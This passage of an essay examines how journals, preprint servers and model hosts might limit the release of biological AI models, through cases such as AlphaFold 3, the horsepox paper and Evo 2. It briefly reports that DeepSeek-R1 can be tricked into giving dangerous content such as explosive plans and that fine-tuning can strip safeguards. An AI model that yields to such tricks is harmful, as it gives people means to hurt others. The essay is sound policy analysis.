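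Conversely, a journal may ask authors to withhold data after their funder has approved a plan to share them. The authors would then have to ask the funder to change the plan, and an editor could help by explaining the decision in writing.

### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Nature published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got a free website for non-commercial use and pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run.

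Within a week, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, had written an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, complaining that Nature had not enforced its own policies. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website allowed ten predictions a day and couldn't handle new drug-like molecules, although this ability was presented in the paper as one of the main results. The scientists thought it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program.

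Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, as saying that the journal considers many factors when deciding about code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases, she said, editors work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. She was describing the general policy and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was too dangerous to release.

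On 22 May, a Nature editorial argued that publishing research from private companies promotes the sharing and verification of knowledge. Bryce Johnson, a graduate student who had signed the letter, replied in Undark that he didn't see how anyone could verify research without the tools to do so. He thought DeepMind should have posted a preprint instead.

By then, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, AlphaFold 3's developers had given in and promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. They published the code in November 2024. Academics could request the weights, but DeepMind decided who got them, as Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* reported. According to a mailing-list message signed Tom (2024), approval took two or three days.

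According to Data Phoenix, DeepMind described the website as a way to support research while protecting its business interests, which included a drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind had also consulted biosecurity experts, but it predicted in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that the model would help researchers with problems such as pandemic preparedness.

Most of the restrictions could have served either purpose:

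| Restriction | Commercial effect | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No code with the paper | Slows competitors | Slows anyone who wants to alter the model |
| Ten predictions a day | Prevents drug searches on a large scale | Prevents harmful searches on a large scale |
| No new drug-like molecules | Protects the most profitable use | May hinder a search for toxic molecules |
| No commercial use | Keeps companies from using the model free of charge | Almost none, since an attacker can ignore a licence |
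| Weights only for approved academics | Keeps the weights from competitors | Lets DeepMind check who is asking |

The ban on commercial use most strongly suggests that safety wasn't the main reason for the restrictions, because it makes sense for a business but does very little for safety. The timing also suggests this. After a protest, the company promised to release the weights, and neither it nor Nature cited a new safety test that had changed the assessment.

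The pseudocode would have been a poor safeguard in any case. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group began using it to reproduce the model soon after publication, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. In October 2025 the OpenFold consortium released a preview of an open counterpart (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). Withholding the code and weights therefore delayed a skilled, well-equipped team by perhaps a year and a half, while scientists without the resources to rebuild the model had to wait.

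### Could a safety exception hide a commercial one?

If a journal grants an exception to its open-science rules and the editor says only that it considered "many factors," readers cannot tell whether authors kept a model private to protect the public or sales. Researchers who suspect a commercial motive will be less willing to accept the next restriction, even if it addresses a real danger.

Companies often have both commercial and safety reasons for restricting a model. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through a programming interface and released only a smaller version openly, which could reduce misuse and also bring in customers. A company's financial interest doesn't prove that its safety concern is false, so the editor has to decide whether the safety reason would justify the restriction by itself.

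There are ways to test this. The authors should tell the editor which harm they are worried about, and an outside assessor should agree that the withheld part would contribute to it. The authors should also apply the restriction to their customers. If any company can buy what a university virologist cannot have, the restriction is mainly commercial. The review date suggested earlier would also help, since a company has little reason to end a profitable restriction voluntarily.

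A journal may still decide that an important company paper is worth publishing without code, but it should then say that it has made a commercial exception, so that readers can judge the paper accordingly. Wankowicz and colleagues would probably object to that too, since they thought the AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed enough for an announcement on a company website but not for a scientific journal.

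### Should openness be the default?

Anthony Gitter, who also signed the AlphaFold 3 letter, told the National Academies workshop that science should be open by default unless there are "very, very specific needs" for control. The history of AlphaFold 2, the previous version, supports his view. Wankowicz and colleagues point out that its developers published the code and the model, and other scientists adapted them to design proteins and predict how proteins assemble.

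Openness also allows more scrutiny than peer review provides. Pastrana reports that only about 25% of reviewers say they have checked a paper's code. If that is typical, much of the checking must happen after publication, when anyone can download the files. A journal that lets authors withhold a model loses most of that checking, even if its own referees had full access.

Restricting models can directly harm defensive work. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale acknowledged that leaving viral data out of ESM3 reduced its scientific value for people who study viruses or develop vaccines. Scientists with little money lose more than others. Wankowicz and colleagues note that training large models is becoming too expensive for universities, so a group that can't get the weights may have no other way to do the research.

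Michael Imperiale questioned whether complete openness should still be the default. He told the National Academies workshop that potentially dangerous work is now cheaper and accessible to many more people than it was decades ago, so scientists should reassess its risks and benefits. Controlled access also has precedents. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on volunteers, checks that applicants are genuine researchers, and the influenza database GISAID requires users to register. Both still support a great deal of genetics and flu research.

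Imperiale's argument depends on how much easier misuse has become. Computing has become cheaper and models easier to run, but the laboratory trial described earlier suggests that beginners still find the practical work hard. His argument therefore applies more strongly to trained groups than to amateurs.

The fact that a release cannot be undone is also a reason to delay it while people test the model, but not to keep the model closed forever. Even a year's delay may matter a lot to someone developing a vaccine.

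Richard Sever suggested a principle from research on human subjects, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". He thought developers could release part of their work and then decide gradually how much more to reveal. Jim Brase objected that developers lose control of a model once anyone else has it, but this applies only if they share copies of the weights.

Authors could publish the article first, then open a controlled server, then give copies to a few vetted groups, and put the weights online last. They would make a separate decision at each step.

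Gitter's default seems right for most biological AI models, because the risk is negligible and the benefits of sharing are well established. For the few with a new and tested ability to make a pandemic worse, it is reasonable to expect the authors to explain why everyone should have the weights. In those cases, Premise 4 is plausible for a restriction on weights, because readers still get the article and many can use the model through a server. It is much less plausible for an outright refusal to publish, because readers could lose the article as well.

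### Managed access as a condition of publication

An editor who wants a middle course can publish the paper on condition that the authors control who gets the model. Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI, propose four risk levels with different access rules:

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the whole model | Who can use it through a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
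| 2. Low | Learns from many kinds of protein or genome, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
| 4. High | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on variants | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason |

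The second level would cause trouble for journals because it would require registration checks for many broad models that carry little risk, and PLOS Biology's policy forbids such restrictions on code unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. A model like ESM-2, which other developers have used to make dozens of new models, might have spread much more slowly under this rule. Carter and Butchello describe their scheme as a starting point that different groups should adapt. A journal could begin with the fourth level and perhaps some of the third, where the case for an exception is stronger.

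#### Who checks the users?

At the second level, someone checks the applicant's email address and institutional affiliation. At the third, Carter and Butchello suggest a video call or an identity document, and evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. At the fourth, the checker also verifies the project, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague.

Developers could decide who gets access themselves, as DeepMind does for AlphaFold 3's weights. But a developer might turn down a competitor or a critic who wants to test its claims. An independent body, like the one that holds the restricted files from Microsoft's DNA screening study, would be fairer. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the National Academies workshop that a tiered system could be fairly easy to build, but that deciding who is responsible for it is harder. She didn't think researchers should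 be responsible.

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at famous institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to review applications. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to give their names because they fear losing funding or facing intimidation over their research interests. A platform run by the US government might put off users in other countries for similar reasons.

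But managed access can also help scientists with few resources. A student without a powerful computer can't do much with a large file of weights, while a good server is easier to use and does the computing. The AlphaFold 3 website gave many people such access, though its daily limit made it useless for large studies. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter and Wheeler recommended collecting information on how people use these tools and why they choose one form of access over another. Journals would need such data to know how many honest users a registration form turns away.

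#### Who pays?

If 400 people a year ask for a model and each check takes an hour, the checks take up about a fifth of a full-time job for as long as people want the model. There are also computing costs and legal fees for the user agreements. A company or national laboratory can handle the work and expense, but a university group may lose the only person who understands the server when a student graduates.

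Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that government funders have an important role because independent academics and small start-ups lack the money. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. One participant in their project suggested that journals create or support platforms themselves. If only a handful of models a year need strict control, publishers could share one service at little cost to each.

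Requiring a service that nobody funds would be unfair to authors. A rich company could pay for it and publish in a leading journal, while a university group with an equally good model could not. The editor should therefore ask who will run the service, and for how long, before requiring it.

#### How does a referee test the model?

Nature Portfolio journals already work with Code Ocean, a company whose platform gives reviewers private access to the code and free computing time. A similar service could help avoid a repeat of Dunbrack's experience by holding a dangerous model and letting reviewers run it without downloading the weights.

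The journal or a third party should run this service during review. If referees use the authors' server, the authors can see every query and may guess who is reviewing the paper. Referees also need more than ten predictions a day, and permission to test the abilities claimed in the paper.

### A claim that nobody can safely check

Suppose a university group submits a paper on Petrel, a fictional model that uses a virus's genome to predict how easily it would spread between people. The group claims that Petrel works even for viruses that do not exist yet, and wants public health agencies to use it as an early warning. The direct way to check this claim would be to make some of the viruses Petrel rates most contagious and see whether they spread.

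James Diggans described the same limit at the National Academies workshop, saying that nobody can make AI-designed proteins in a laboratory to see if they are "excellent weapons". Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could do some risky experiments under strict controls. Another participant thought that if there is an even chance of creating something worse than any existing virus, researchers should stop the work without testing it. Petrel finds the argument for stopping more convincing, because a journal's need for evidence is a poor reason to make a new pandemic virus.

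The referee can still test part of the claim. The authors could retrain Petrel without the most recent natural variants and put that version on a secure server that accepts only known sequences. The referee would pick 100 pairs of those variants and ask Petrel which variant in each pair spread faster. If Petrel got 90 right, its true accuracy on such pairs would probably be between about 83% and 94%. This test needs at most 200 sequences, all from viruses that already exist. Someone looking for a worse virus would want to score thousands of invented sequences, and the server would reject them.

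Success would show that Petrel can rank natural variants, but an invented virus might differ from them in ways absent from its training data. The authors could add a test on a harmless substitute, such as a virus that infects only bacteria, much as EvolutionaryScale tests models on peaceful tasks. That would show that the method can work for new designs of one kind of virus, but the referee would have to guess whether it also works for viruses that infect people.

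The editor could publish the paper if the authors limit their claim to natural variants and keep the weights private. If they insist on the larger claim, the editor should reject the paper because no referee can check that claim. Other scientists would lose little they could have relied on, so the case for rejection doesn't depend on how much anyone values openness.

The authors could also give the journal sealed predictions for new variants, and a referee could compare them a year later with what the variants did. This would be slow and would test the predictions only on viruses that arise naturally, but nobody would have to make a virus.

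## Authors who take a refused paper to another journal

Premise 5 is that refusing a paper keeps a dangerous model, or its most useful parts, out of circulation. It fails most simply when another journal publishes the paper.

Most resubmission is harmless. An editor finds a paper too narrow, or a reviewer finds a gap in the evidence, and the authors fix what they can and try a journal that suits the work better. Venue shopping is when a journal refuses a paper because it considers the work too dangerous, and the authors try other journals without making the work any safer. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that better training might keep researchers from avoiding strict journals in this way.

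It can be hard to tell ordinary resubmission from an attempt to evade a refusal made on safety grounds. An editor can cite both a lack of novelty and a biosecurity risk in the same letter, and authors may sincerely believe that the first journal misjudged the risk. The next editor may not know that another journal refused the paper.

### Where refused papers go

Vincent Calcagno, a French ecologist, and his colleagues traced the history of published papers in *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* (2012). They emailed authors about virtually all the articles that 923 bioscience journals published between 2006 and 2008, more than 215,000. They obtained submission histories for over 80,000 of them, or 37%, according to McGill University's *Study of research-paper submissions sheds new light*.

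*Mapping the Flow of Rejected Manuscripts* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012) reports that about 75% of the published articles it covers had been submitted first to the journal that published them. The other quarter, roughly 20,000 articles, had gone first to a different journal and typically moved to one with a slightly lower impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles.

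Trying a second journal is therefore common, but the survey can't show how often it succeeds, because it covered only published articles and missed every paper that all journals refused or that the authors abandoned. The figures also don't separate refusals over danger from refusals over quality, and they date from before biologists routinely posted preprints.

To measure how often refused papers go to other journals, publishers would have to search those journals for the manuscripts they refused. They could do this with papers refused over biosecurity, though each publisher would have so few that they would need to pool their results.

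### The horsepox paper

In the clearest example, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from scratch in 2016. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work because it hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine from the virus. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Critics feared that a published account would help someone re-create smallpox.

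Two journals had rejected the paper by July 2017, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*. Evans said then that he didn't want to give detailed instructions and was struggling with how much to include in the next version. The following month, Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) predicted that a journal would probably publish the work eventually. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018.

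NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that at least one journal that declined the horsepox paper noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) also attributes the refusals at least partly to biosecurity. Neither account names the journals or quotes their letters, so biosecurity may not have been the deciding reason.

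PLOS ONE sent the paper to its publisher's dual-use committee. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well. He and about six other members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. They agreed unanimously that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. In their view, the study relied on known methods and contained no new information that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox.

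Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor, defended this conclusion in *Synthetic viruses* (2018), arguing that the publication did not greatly change the likelihood of smallpox returning. Pandora Report called the committee's claim misleading and pointed out that the United States already stockpiled a safer smallpox vaccine. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told NPR that the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* took an intermediate position, concluding that the paper would help highly experienced people, though they might still need more time and money.

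The committee may also have overestimated the need for the work. The paper described the only known natural specimen of horsepox as unavailable, but Evans told NPR that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have supplied it for research. He had worried that old restrictions on the sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine.

Evans and Noyce were fairly open about the risks. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018), they report that they asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the refused paper and used the advice in preparing the final text. This makes the case at most a mild form of venue shopping, but the refusals didn't prevent publication.

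Tonix also had a reason to keep trying. Its head, Seth Lederman, said the company couldn't communicate with investors and partners without publishing. A start-up with a new protein model could be in the same position.

### The chance that one journal accepts

Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had written to PLOS ONE to oppose publication. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), he pointed out that even if several journals refuse such a paper, its authors need only one that will publish it.

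Suppose each journal has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous paper and decides independently of the others. The chance that *n* journals all refuse it is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is about 41% for five journals and 65% for ten. To keep that chance to 10% for ten journals, each would need about a 99% chance of refusing the paper.

Even a 90% chance of refusal looks high, given how seldom journals have refused papers over biosecurity. If each journal had a 50% chance of refusing, the authors would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one willing journal among ten.

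In practice, journals' decisions aren't independent, because editors read much the same manuscript and may consult the same experts. In the extreme case, where all the journals follow the verdict of a single panel, the chance of acceptance stays at 10% no matter how many journals the authors try.

A more realistic case lies somewhere between. Suppose 80% of dangerous papers are obviously dangerous, and each journal refuses them 99% of the time. The other 20% are debatable, and each journal refuses them only 54% of the time. The average refusal rate is still 90%, but the results are different:

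| Journals tried | Independent decisions | Obvious and debatable papers | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 10% |

The 28% is an average of two very different groups of papers. An obviously dangerous paper submitted to ten journals in turn has about a 10% chance of acceptance, while one whose danger is debatable is almost certain to be accepted. The danger of the horsepox paper was debatable, and the danger of papers on AI models often will be too, since nobody can safely test the worst things a model might do.

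These calculations overstate the danger because authors may give up before trying ten journals, and journals also reject papers for ordinary reasons. But they also assume that authors choose journals at random, when authors who know which editors are relaxed about biosecurity can submit to them first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general version of this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can alone take an action that affects everyone, and each honestly judges whether it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, so the action happens too often, even if nobody is selfish or careless.

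Suppose publishing a paper would do 10 points more harm than good on some scale. Ten committees estimate this figure, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. About one committee in ten will wrongly conclude that publication does more good than harm. If all ten see the paper, the most favorable estimate will be, on average, about 2 points more good than harm, and there is about a two in three chance that at least one committee will want to publish.

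The committee that approves a paper after others have refused it may be as good as they are at judging risk. It may have made the largest error in the paper's favour this time, and another committee might do so with the next paper.

PLOS ONE may still have been right to publish the horsepox paper. Scientists value resubmission because it keeps one overcautious editor from blocking a paper that would do good. But the curse gives a committee reason to be less confident once it learns that others have refused the same paper because of the risk. The refusals of the horsepox paper had been in the press since July 2017, so PLOS ONE's committee could have taken them into account. It is unclear whether it did, because the committee hasn't published its deliberations.

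### When journals would refuse if others did

A committee might also agree that a paper is dangerous and still be tempted to publish it, because important papers bring a journal attention and citations. An editor may reason that if the paper will appear anyway, it might as well appear in their journal.

Suppose two journals, A and B, can each accept or refuse a dangerous paper. Here are two possible sets of payoffs for A, where higher numbers are better. B's payoffs mirror A's.

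| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if it cares most about prestige | A's payoff if it cares most about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | Refuse | 4 | 2 |
| Accept | Accept | 1 | 1 |

If A cares most about prestige, the journals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accepting the paper, whatever the other does. Accepting gets A 4 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 1 instead of 0 if B accepts. B reasons the same way, so both are willing to accept and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had refused. A promise to refuse wouldn't help unless the journal lost something by breaking it.

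If A cares most about safety, the journals face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to refuse as long as the other does. A's payoff is 3 if both refuse and only 2 if it publishes alone. But if A expects B to accept, refusing achieves nothing and A may as well accept. The journals can therefore cooperate without a penalty for breaking promises, as long as each trusts the other to refuse.

That trust is harder to achieve with more journals. Suppose B now stands for nine other journals, so the paper stays unpublished only if all nine refuse it. With these payoffs, A should refuse if it thinks the chance that all nine will refuse is above 50%. If A is 90% sure of each journal separately, that chance is only 39%, so A accepts. To refuse, A would need to be about 93% sure of each one.

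Established journals are probably closer to the assurance problem, because one paper adds little to their reputation and a scandal could seriously damage it. A new journal that needs submissions may be closer to the prisoner's dilemma. PLOS ONE's stated reasons fit neither, since its committee believed it was right to publish the horsepox paper. A shared assessment might have changed the committee's mind, but a penalty for publishing dangerous work would not have, because the committee didn't consider the work dangerous.

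### What a refusal can still achieve

Refusal can delay publication. If each journal independently refuses a paper with a probability of 90%, authors who keep submitting will be refused nine times on average before a journal accepts. At two months per refusal, that is a delay of a year and a half. DNA suppliers could improve their screening in that time, as they did before Microsoft's researchers published their study.

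The horsepox delay was less useful. At least six months passed between the first refusals and publication, but newspapers had already reported that the synthesis worked, so the delay held back only the details. One letter to PLOS ONE asked why the journal couldn't withhold some of those details for longer, to allow a broader discussion. Ron Atlas, a committee member, saw the letters only a few days before publication and doubted that they would have changed his opinion.

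A refusal might also warn other editors, but only if they hear about it. Editors would do better to warn each other privately, because a public warning can itself do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that public condemnation can show bad actors which approaches experts consider particularly dangerous. Esvelt, in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), thought this had happened with horsepox, because the media coverage spelled out what the methods implied.

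Calcagno's survey gives little reason to expect that a dangerous paper, once refused, will attract less notice in a lesser journal. Papers that changed journals usually moved only slightly down in rank, and they received more citations on average than papers that hadn't started elsewhere. The survey doesn't show how many citations the same papers would have received at their first choice, so they may still have lost some readers. But a person looking for a way to cause harm can search for a paper just as easily in a minor journal, and the dispute over horsepox made PLOS ONE's paper famous.

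The most useful reply to the objection that authors can go to another journal is that they may agree to changes in order to publish in a prestigious one. An editor can therefore offer to publish the article if the weights stay private. Refusing outright gives up that influence, and the next journal may publish the article without any conditions.

The next journal could make matters worse. Suppose the first editor asks the developers of Hasp, the fictional protein-design model, to withhold its code and weights, and they submit the paper elsewhere. If the second journal requires open code, its policy will cause the release that the first editor tried to prevent. Responsible authors, like the national laboratory group with the restricted epidemic model, may instead have to try several journals to find an editor who lets them be careful.

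Negotiated changes can have drawbacks too. Lewis and colleagues report that the botulinum toxin researchers had themselves asked permission to leave the sequence out of their papers, and argue that the omission severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later obtained strains of the organism, their results contradicted the finding that existing antitoxins didn't work. An editor who agrees to withhold material should therefore arrange for a few other groups to test it.

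### If the weights are already public

Most of these replies are weaker once anyone can download the model. The journal can then delay only the article, which hinders an attacker only if the article explains something that users couldn't easily work out from the files, such as which kinds of fine-tuning work best.

The authors can still agree to changes, such as taking down the official copy of the weights and cancelling plans to release a stronger version. Private copies would remain, but people who first heard of the model later would have more trouble finding one.

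A private warning is still useful, mainly to people outside publishing. A company that hosts models could check whether it has a copy of the model, and DNA suppliers could test whether their screening catches the model's designs. Other journals could do little more than deny the authors credit.

The strongest reply is that fewer researchers will hear about the model or build on it without an article in a well-known journal. But most of those researchers would have used it for good purposes, so much of the harm is to legitimate research.

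Once a model's weights are public, journals can't keep the model from anyone by refusing the paper together, so a journal that cares about safety has much less reason to join them. It might still refuse in order to discourage other developers from releasing dangerous models before review, but this works only if those developers want a journal article enough to wait for one.

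## Models released before or without a journal paper

Many developers release a model before any journal has seen the paper, or never write a paper. University groups and research institutes often post the weights with a preprint and submit the manuscript afterwards. Companies may describe a model only in a technical report, a blog post or a system card (a document about the model's tests, limits and safeguards). Other developers put code or weights on a hosting site with little more than a page of instructions.

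Researchers who post a preprint will probably submit a manuscript to a journal eventually, and its editors can still ask for changes then. Editors may never hear of a model that somebody uploaded without a paper.

### Months of public use before publication

The table gives dates for four well-known models. It includes DeepSeek-R1, a general language model rather than a biological one, because the review it went through after release was unusually well documented.

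| Model | Public access began | What people could get | Journal article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 25 June 2024 | Weights of the smallest version; larger versions through the company | *Science*, January 2025 | about 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Weights | *Nature*, 17 September 2025 | about 8 months |
| Evo 2 | 19 February 2025 | Weights, code and training data | *Nature*, early March 2026 | just over a year |
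| AlphaGenome | 25 June 2025 | A free service for non-commercial research; weights in January 2026 | *Nature*, 28 January 2026 | about 7 months |

Journals accept papers some weeks before they publish them, so the editors made up their minds a little earlier than these dates suggest.

Evo 2 had the longest gap between preprint and journal article. Arc Institute announced the preprint, and AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026) covered the Nature article in early March 2026. By then, according to Arc Institute, people had downloaded the model over 88,000 times from the software-sharing site GitHub and over 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They had also downloaded the training data more than 48,000 times. These figures overstate the number of users because many downloads are repeats or come from automated software, but nobody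 could have recalled all the copies.

Other scientists had also begun to change the model. One group used Evo 2 to train a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds. The smaller model needs about 500 times less time and memory.

Laboratory results can stay private for longer than weights. In the year after the preprint, Arc's researchers and their collaborators tested some of Evo 2's designs in living cells. In one experiment, they designed stretches of DNA to be more accessible in one human cell line than in another, and 4 of the 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference. These results are harmless, but an attacker using a dangerous model would want to know which of its designs work. An editor who receives the paper after the weights are out could still ask the authors to withhold that information.

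Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in human DNA affect gene activity, in an order that gave a gatekeeper more chance to act. Avsec and Latysheva (2025), in *AlphaGenome*, announced a preprint and a free service, and said that Google DeepMind planned to release the model later. Nature published *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* seven months after that announcement, and DeepMind made the model available the same month. Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* offers the weights and the code to run them. Before that release, Nature's editors could have negotiated over the weights, although scientists were already using the service.

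Negotiating over AlphaGenome's weights alone might not have been enough. Avsec and Latysheva report that a single model took four hours to train on data from large public collections, so a well-equipped team with the training code could soon have trained its own.

EvolutionaryScale had already released a small, open version of ESM3 when *Science* published the paper. The company launched the model in June 2024, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* (2024). VentureBeat's *Meta alum launches AI biology model* reports that the open version had 1.4 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while the versions offered to businesses had up to 98 billion. An editor could have done little about the open version but could still have asked how the company checked people who wanted to use the larger ones.

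### What preprint servers check

A preprint server often receives a paper months before a journal finishes with it. Richard Sever told the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, screen submissions for potentially dangerous material. Papers that look riskier go through further levels of review, much as at ASM. But Sever said preprint servers evaluate papers much more loosely than clinical journals do and need more resources. "We need a process for knowing what is something we should worry about," he said.

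Authors use preprints because posting one is fast, so a preprint server can't spend months on an assessment. An automatic screen like the one Sharma and colleagues tried on bioRxiv papers would be quick, but staff would still need someone to consult about the papers it flagged.

A preprint server controls only the manuscript. Evo 2's developers posted their paper on bioRxiv and their code on GitHub, so the code would have remained public even if bioRxiv had rejected the paper.

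Even so, a question from a preprint server could be more useful than the same question from a journal. If authors plan to release the weights on the day the preprint appears, the server's staff may be the last outsiders who can ask them to wait. Valda Vinson of Science suggested at the workshop that preprint servers put more emphasis on risk assessment and decide whether a paper needs a further check before it goes online. A short form could ask where the weights are and when the authors intend to release them. Authors could ignore the server's advice, but they would receive it while they could still delay the release.

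### A late review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of R1 in January 2025. By the time Nature published the R1 paper eight months later, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The article says R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

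In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had trained R1 on and how safe the model was, and toned down descriptions that made it sound human. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it was built on. In their replies to the referees, the researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the model's web data would have included some text written by AI.

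In the published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections. They tested R1 in several languages and against attempts to get round its safeguards, and rated its safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating improved when they added a separate risk control system, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

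This information could help people decide whether to use R1 and which protections to add, but it couldn't keep anyone from getting the model. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said that it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks if developers don't share this kind of information.

One advantage of late review is that referees can test a public model themselves. AlphaFold 3's reviewer had to judge the paper without the code. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, another of R1's reviewers, said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could check and improve its methods.

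Nature accepted DeepSeek's paper even though the company didn't publish its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a critic of the study, asks what standards should apply when journals publish large models as scientific achievements. For a biological model, the data can matter more than anything else in the paper, because they help show which abilities fine-tuning might restore. A journal that reviews such a model after its release should insist on at least a precise description of the data, since it can no longer do much about the weights.

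### Models that never reach an editor

Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that many people who develop these tools don't care about publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process". He didn't estimate how many, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of notable models that first appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. An estimate based on Epoch AI's list of 1,196 biological models would be misleading, because Epoch AI found most of them by searching for papers. Researchers could get a better estimate by randomly sampling models from hosting sites and checking whether and when a paper followed.

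The table has a similar bias, since it includes only models that ended up in a journal. Three of the four came from companies, but that doesn't show that companies usually publish in the end. The largest AI companies normally announce a new language model with a blog post and a system card, and R1's peer review was news because it was unusual.

A system card can contain more safety testing than a journal article would, but the company chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. If it leaves out the most worrying test, no editor can delay the release until someone runs it. Several workshop participants noted that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in traditional journals, and thought these researchers might benefit from more specific guidelines.

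A company can also change its safeguards from one model to the next. EvolutionaryScale left viral sequences out of ESM3, but Nick Sofroniew told the workshop that the company would continue to weigh the risks and benefits of including them in future models. Including them may be the right decision, especially for vaccine research. But if the company announced such a model only on its website, Science, which published the ESM3 paper, would have no say in it.

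When a developer uploads a model without any paper, the hosting site is the only outsider in a position to check it. Hugging Face lets developers require users to request access before downloading a model. This helps careful developers limit access, but careless ones can leave the setting off. A host can also take files down, but other users may already have copies. Evo 2's code on GitHub had 380 forks (copies in other users' accounts), which would normally remain if Arc deleted the original.

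Some hosts check what they publish. Jennifer Gibson told the National Academies workshop that people at Dryad, the data repository, look at every submission for sensitive or private data. If Dryad decides not to publish a dataset, its staff direct the authors to a repository that controls access more tightly. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which also hosts models, chose to build a single framework for managing risks across all biological models.

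Checking each upload by hand would be much harder for a site with a vast number of them. A large host could start with biological models and ask their developers the same few questions a journal would. Vinson thought repositories could also watch for advances that make existing files more dangerous. A host is well placed to do this because it still has the files years later. She also pointed out repositories may need money for the extra work.

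### Who would wait for a journal?

Journals have the most influence over people who need to publish articles. A doctoral student may need one to get a job, and a laboratory head may need several to win the next grant. Journals also have influence across borders. Girish Patangay warned the workshop that computational work is easy to move, so people could avoid controls by setting up in another part of the world. They would still face the same journals if they wanted to publish. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, answered questions from referees chosen by a journal in London.

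Releasing a model before journal publication brings scientific credit. Other researchers had cited the Evo 2 preprint over 200 times before Nature published the paper. Developers who wait for a journal risk losing some citations, and another group may release a similar model first.

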